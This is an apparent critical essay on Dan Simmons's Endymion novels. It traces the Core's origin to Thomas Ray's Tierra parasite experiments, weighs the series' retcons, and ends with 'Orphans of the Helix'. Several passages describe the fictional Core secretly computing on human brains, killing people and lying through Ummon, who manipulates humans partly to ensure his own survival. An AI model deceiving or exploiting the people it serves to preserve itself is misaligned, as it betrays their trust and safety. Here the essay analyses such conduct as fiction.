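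Bauer, writing as a Christian, objects that this only widens science to include the spiritual. Her point also applies to Father Tse, who was wrong about the Pax when he insisted that grace, not the cruciform, raises the dead. But the novel similarly treats the first Easter as physics that nobody at the time understood, so Tse would find no more room for grace in Aenea's version than in the Core's.

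### The case for keeping the cross

The cruciform does give people their lives back, and Simmons shows how much that is worth. Tse has not yet died and says he does not fear the day he will. He adds that millions gave their lives to Christ when they could expect no tangible reward like this, and that billions now accept the gift with gratitude. In the third chapter, Raul spends his last night arguing with a voice in his head. It tells him that he would owe the Church a life of service but would at least have a life, and that anything is better than feeding the fish in the bay. In the morning he half expects a priest to come with a final offer. None comes, and Raul admits he cannot say whether he would have changed his mind.

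The later revelations make that choice much easier. TV Tropes complains that the novels set up a real debate between endless life that harms the spirit and a short life in harmony with the universe, then avoid it. Immortality turns out to damage the universe and enslave people to machines that need them to keep dying. The complaint is largely fair, since hardly anyone who knew this would need Aenea's philosophy to persuade them to remove the cruciform.

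Raul's first refusal holds up better than the rest because he made it before he knew any of this. The history of the Pax justifies his reluctance to owe the Church his obedience, but that is an objection only to the Church's terms. Changing those terms, as a believer could reasonably suggest, would not make the cruciform acceptable, because in the novels every resurrection harms the Void, whoever controls it.

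Aenea's side has a weakness too. She is supposed to attract independent, questioning people, but they seldom ask what they are losing. TV Tropes observes that they accept her revelations at face value and do whatever she tells them.

### Aenea's death

Communion spreads slowly because each person has to drink it. After the attack on the Biosphere, Aenea escapes in a treeship, a living tree that flies through space, and freecasts it to one system after another. At each stop she drops off passengers who will keep sharing the communion. Even so, she could have reached only a small part of the Pax before its forces caught her.

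Aenea goes to Pacem and confronts the Pope, and the guards arrest her and Raul. Nemes tortures her, and Lourdusamy burns her alive. Most of humanity feels her death through the Void. TV Tropes says that only her tormentors don't feel it, so they don't know anyone else is present.

The broadcast reaches so many people that it evidently does not depend on communion. For the Pax this is a disaster that no censorship could have prevented. In the opening chapter of *The Rise of Endymion*, journalists wait for the Church's permission to report a pope's death, but here billions of believers learn directly, from the victim's side, what their Church does to a prisoner. Worlds rise against both the Pax and the Core. *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos* (2025), a paper for the American Academy of Religion, treats this "universal force of empathy" as the heart of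 the series.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes Aenea as arranging her own martyrdom. She can see parts of the future, but she walks into the Vatican anyway. Lourdusamy therefore gives her teaching the near-universal audience it had lacked.

The Pax has sealed Raul in an execution cell in orbit around the planet Armaghast. A random radioactive decay will eventually release cyanide into the cell, and any attempt to break the hull would release it at once. Raul writes his account of Aenea there, then freecasts out, leaving the hull intact.

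## Why the Core is selfish, and which earlier claims are overturned

In the account Raul writes in his cell, Aenea traces the Core's treatment of people to its ancestry. The Core descends from self-copying computer programs that evolved by preying on one another, and it still lives at the expense of other minds.

In the first two novels, the Core's hostility seemed political, with three factions disagreeing about what to do about humanity. In the new history, all three inherited their selfishness. TV Tropes contrasts the earlier books' machine god, which the Core would design and build, with the later idea that artificial intelligences evolve through competition and predation "much as humans do".

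Simmons took the idea from a real experiment. In the acknowledgements to *The Rise of Endymion*, he thanks Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of *Wired*, for describing in *Out of Control* how artificial life evolved from tiny creatures. The Czech edition gives their size as eighty bits, which must be a mistake for bytes, because the first creature was eighty instructions long and each instruction took up one byte of memory.

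Kelly was optimistic about autonomous machines. The journalist Tony Durham, who interviewed him for Times Higher Education, summarised the book's argument as a case for letting machines fend and learn for themselves, because machines with some autonomy will serve people better. Kelly told Durham he now thought technology in general was "100 per cent positive". The Core is completely autonomous and serves the Hegemony very well for centuries, while secretly using its citizens' brains. Simmons evidently accepted Kelly's account of how such minds might arise but didn't share his confidence about the result. Simmons still told the writer Philip Purser-Hallard that *Out of Control* had the best discussion of people's relationship to their autonomous creations.

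### The eighty-instruction ancestor

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, made the creatures. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, Spanish for "Earth", a simulated computer in which small programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray treated processor time as energy and memory as living space.

The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Only the program that owns a block can write in it, but any other program can read and run its code. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts killing programs. Older ones generally die first, but errors move a program up the reaper's queue. Tierra also flips bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents.

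Ray started each run with a single ancestor, a program that can only copy itself. It finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size for a daughter and calls a routine that copies the program into it. Ray wrote the ancestor to help debug the simulator and gave it no special capacity to evolve. After Tierra has executed about 400,000 instructions, the ancestor has about 375 descendants and the memory is full.

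Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop could run in under an hour. Ray shows how a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor uses short patterns to mark important places in its code, and a change to instruction 42 turns the mark for the copying routine into the mark for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much. Its daughter has no copying routine, so it can reproduce only by running the routine of an intact program nearby, usually within 200 to 400 instructions.

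Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the original parasite, until a parasite of 51 instructions appeared that could overcome it. Then came hyperparasites, which exploit parasites. One was again 80 instructions long and differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite borrows a hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the parasite's record of its position and length with its own. From then on, the processor makes copies of the hyperparasite.

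Nobody designed these strategies. Ray expected freely evolving programs to discover "means of mutual exploitation" that people would never think of, a description that would also fit the cruciform.

### What a parasite needs from its host

When conditions favour small programs, the 45-instruction parasite has an advantage over its host, but it cannot displace the host completely. As hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a host's copying routine to use it. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper kills them sooner, and the hosts recover. When Ray turned mutation off and left the two together, their numbers rose and fell in cycles, as those of predators and prey do.

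The Core has a similar reason to keep people alive. Killing everyone, as the Volatiles wanted, would destroy the brains it computes on. Unlike a Tierran parasite, the Core can foresee a shortage of hosts, and the cruciform is a good precaution because it brings dead hosts back.

This is not very reassuring, because the Core can apparently survive without people, though less well. It got through the years between the Fall and the taming of the cruciform with hardly any carriers. It also runs its own thoughts on its hosts' processors, whereas Ray's parasite has its own processor and borrows code. In both respects the Core is closer to the hyperparasite, which can reproduce alone but does better by capturing other programs' processors. Ray's hyperparasites drove the parasites they exploited to extinction and carried on without them.

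The comparison fails in other ways too. A parasite in Tierra harms its host only by adding competition, whereas the Core murders people. The Core's members also plan, argue and lie, while Ray's programs have no motives, so "selfish" can only describe which of them leave the most copies. Ray kept his programs inside a simulated computer partly because programs evolving in real machine code might turn into viruses that were hard to eradicate, which is roughly what happened with the Core.

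Parasites even made Ray's world more varied. He ran a community of 20 sizes of host for 30 million instructions, and only the eight smallest survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, were left after 35 million. The Core makes humanity less varied. In *Hyperion* the Web's people live in copies of Old Earth's cultures, and in *Endymion* whole non-Christian populations vanish. In Locus' *Hyperion Revealed* (1997), Simmons calls ecology the most complex thing human beings encounter, but he seems to have borrowed Ray's predators and left out much of the ecology around them.

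### What changed between the two stories

The Core's ancestry is new information, but several other revelations contradict what readers had already been told.

| Subject | *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion* | *Endymion* and *The Rise of Endymion* |
|---|---|---|
| Old Earth | The Core destroyed it with a black hole | Another power moved it, and it survives |
| Aenea's father | Ummon created him as a Core experiment | His mind came from an intelligence outside the Core |
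| The Shrike | It hunts Empathy, a part of humanity's future god | It protects Aenea from the Core's killers |
| The Void Which Binds | It is another part of that god | It is a medium that contains space and time |
| The fatline | It sends messages by tachyons, faster-than-light particles | It sends them through the Void |

Earth turns out to be 160,000 light-years away in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, orbiting a star like the Sun. Aenea spends four years there as apprentice to a cybrid of the architect Frank Lloyd Wright, and another community has gathered in Jerusalem around a cybrid of Jesus. The characters call the powers that moved Earth the Lions and Tigers and Bears. At the end of the novel A. Bettik, the android who has travelled with Aenea and Raul, proves to be an observer for an advanced alien race that also uses the Void. Earth's survival means that the Core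 did not destroy the planet, though it may have tried to, and that the Core was never the most powerful intelligence in the story.

The Shrike's change of side is harder to reconcile with the earlier books, in which it hunted Empathy. Now it guards a woman who teaches empathy. It also leaves the region of the Time Tombs, where it stayed throughout the first story, and follows her from world to world.

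How readers understand the Ultimate Intelligence now depends largely on how far they trust Ummon. Only he describes the machine god as finished and at war. Without his account, readers have only Johnny's report of an unfinished project. The human god is also somewhat less clearly defined now that the Void is a medium and no longer one of that god's three parts.

TV Tropes says that Ummon was "lying through his teeth most of the time" to manipulate the people he spoke to. That may be too sweeping, since he was right that the Core was using human brains, and it goes on doing so through the cruciform. He was wrong about Aenea's father, if she is to be believed. He also wanted to survive, and frightened humans were useful to him whether or not everything he told them was true.

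### Blaming the poet

Simmons makes most of these changes possible through Martin Silenus's *Cantos*, because a mistake in the first two novels can be the poet's mistake.

In chapter 2 of *The Rise of Endymion*, on her sixteenth birthday, Aenea says that her father's mind was not really part of the Core. Raul objects that, according to the *Cantos*, Ummon created the Keats cybrids and told her father they were an experiment. Aenea answers that Martin Silenus, who wrote the *Cantos*, told the truth as well as he could, but there were things he didn't understand. Raul admits that he doesn't understand them either and drops the subject.

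Her explanation is plausible, though limited. Silenus heard neither conversation with Ummon, an intelligence that talks in riddles, so he had at best a second-hand report. The Consul likewise heard the story of Old Earth's destruction from the Ousters. Simmons mostly corrects what characters had been told and leaves unchanged the large events that readers saw for themselves, such as Gladstone's order and the failure of the farcasters.

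The drawback is that a poet's fallibility can excuse almost anything, including Simmons changing his mind. Raul, the later narrator, isn't wholly reliable either. He says he told the truth in the first part of his story, then that he tried to, then adds "mostly". Much of what he knows about the Core comes from Aenea, whom he loves and whom the Core is trying to kill.

Aenea also chooses what to tell Raul. In the week of her birthday she already knows that the Pope has died, but she doesn't mention it. Later she tells Raul that she married someone and had a child while they were apart, which breaks his heart. He learns only after her death on Pacem that he is the husband, and that she travelled forward in time to spend those two years with him. These omissions don't make her history of the Core false, but she is the Core's enemy and is good at leaving things out. The Core could fairly reply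 that humans are descended from predators too, and that the Consul helped to exterminate intelligent species on the Hegemony's orders.

### Does the revision cheat?

Simmons anticipated the objection. He told Locus that revealing a narrator as unreliable is sometimes "a dirty trick", and that he had already done it in *The Fall of Hyperion*, which changed the meaning of things in *Hyperion*. This precedent helps his case because readers who accepted the first revision had some warning that there might be another.

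In his entry on Simmons in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, John Clute thinks the second story turns the first into "a shell game". He considers the destruction of the farcasters a "gimmick", and the powers that manipulated everyone in *Hyperion* pieces in a larger game run by Aenea. Clute means this partly as praise, since he considers the series definitive for the space opera of the 1990s. "Gimmick" seems too strong, because Gladstone's order ended the Hegemony and cost millions of lives, even though the Core survived. But if Clute is right that Aenea runs the larger game, that is another reason to be careful with her version of history.

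Other reviewers disagree about how well the changes work. Allbery, writing in 2004 after a second reading, calls the retconning (rewriting a story's established past) "blatant at times" and says Simmons simply declares parts of the original story invented or mistaken. He still counts the novel among his favourites, mainly because of Aenea. Sauve, in *The Rise of Endymion, Dan Simmons*, is happier with the answers and thinks they improve *Endymion* in retrospect by giving its long chase a point. But he notices some inconsistencies, including villains who seem all-powerful except when someone fights them bare-handed. Fantasy Literature's *The Rise of Endymion by Dan Simmons* suggests the conclusion may be "too pat" for such volatile material.

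The new history also takes a lot of explaining. Kara.Reviews' *Review of The Rise of Endymion* complains of endless exposition that Simmons "barely deigns to dress up as dialogue", although the reviewer enjoyed the ideas. It also calls the Core's master plan "ho-hum", standard stuff for an evil artificial intelligence. That is fair to the plan, but the origin story is less standard because it needs no malfunction or sudden decision to rebel. The Core's ancestors survived by exploiting whatever was near them, which eventually included humans.

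Some of the corrections are better than others. The Core's ancestry gives its behaviour a cause that the first two novels lacked. The change to how the fatline works is a minor tidying-up. Moving Aenea's father outside the Core is a loss, because he had been the best evidence that a member of the Core could be unselfish.

### Whether the Core could change

In *Hyperion*, Johnny loves a human being and dies in her company. If his mind never belonged to the Core, he shows that an artificial intelligence can be generous, but not that the Core's own members could become so. The same is true of Aenea, whose parents are a human and an artificial mind. Ummon belongs to the Core and opposes the Ultimates, but mainly because he doesn't want their god to consume him.

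According to TV Tropes, at least one passage in the later novels speculates that the Core may eventually evolve towards cooperation and symbiosis with humanity. Ray's results make this more believable than the history of parasites might suggest. After the hyperparasites had taken over, their populations consisted largely of close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control to one another. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved to sit between them and intercept it. Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two programs, of 46 and 64 instructions, which could reproduce only together and formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether one like it had ever evolved unaided. Descendants of predators can evidently come to depend on one another, though they may need outside intervention to do so.

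Recent criticism has taken up the hopeful possibility. *Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy in Dan Simmons’s Hyperion Cantos*, the 2025 conference paper, lists "human and AI convergence" among the ways Simmons imagines people going beyond their present limits, and connects it to Teilhard's belief in an evolving humanity. Saunders goes further and argues that the novels treat artificial intelligence as continuous with human consciousness rather than as its rival. This reading fits Aenea much better than it fits the Core, which spends all four books competing with people or living off them.

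The best evidence for a change comes from Simmons's novella "Orphans of the Helix" (1999), a sequel set more than 481 years after *The Rise of Endymion*, long after the defeat of the Pax. Five artificial intelligences, apparently once part of the Core, look after a starship carrying about 600,000 colonists, most of them asleep. Simmons models the five on Japanese literary figures, including the novelist Lady Murasaki and the poet Bashō. When a distress call arrives, four of the five decide it is worth investigating, and they wake some of the crew.

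The call comes from settlers living in a vast ring of trees around a star. Every 57 years an ancient automatic harvester arrives to gather food, air and water, and it destroys their homes because it is programmed to treat them as an infestation. The crew could easily destroy the harvester but refuse because its builders might starve. They find the builders in a neighbouring system and explain the harm it does. The builders are horrified and reprogram it at once.

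Like Ray's parasites, the harvester does its damage without malice. The five intelligences have what the Core always wanted, hundreds of thousands of helpless human brains in their care, and they keep the colonists safe. Near the end, Petyr, the son of Aenea and Raul, appears on the bridge with the Shrike. He eases a conflict in Bashō's mind and suggests a pleasant but challenging system for the colonists to settle. The crew have gone back to sleep by then, so the machines take them there.
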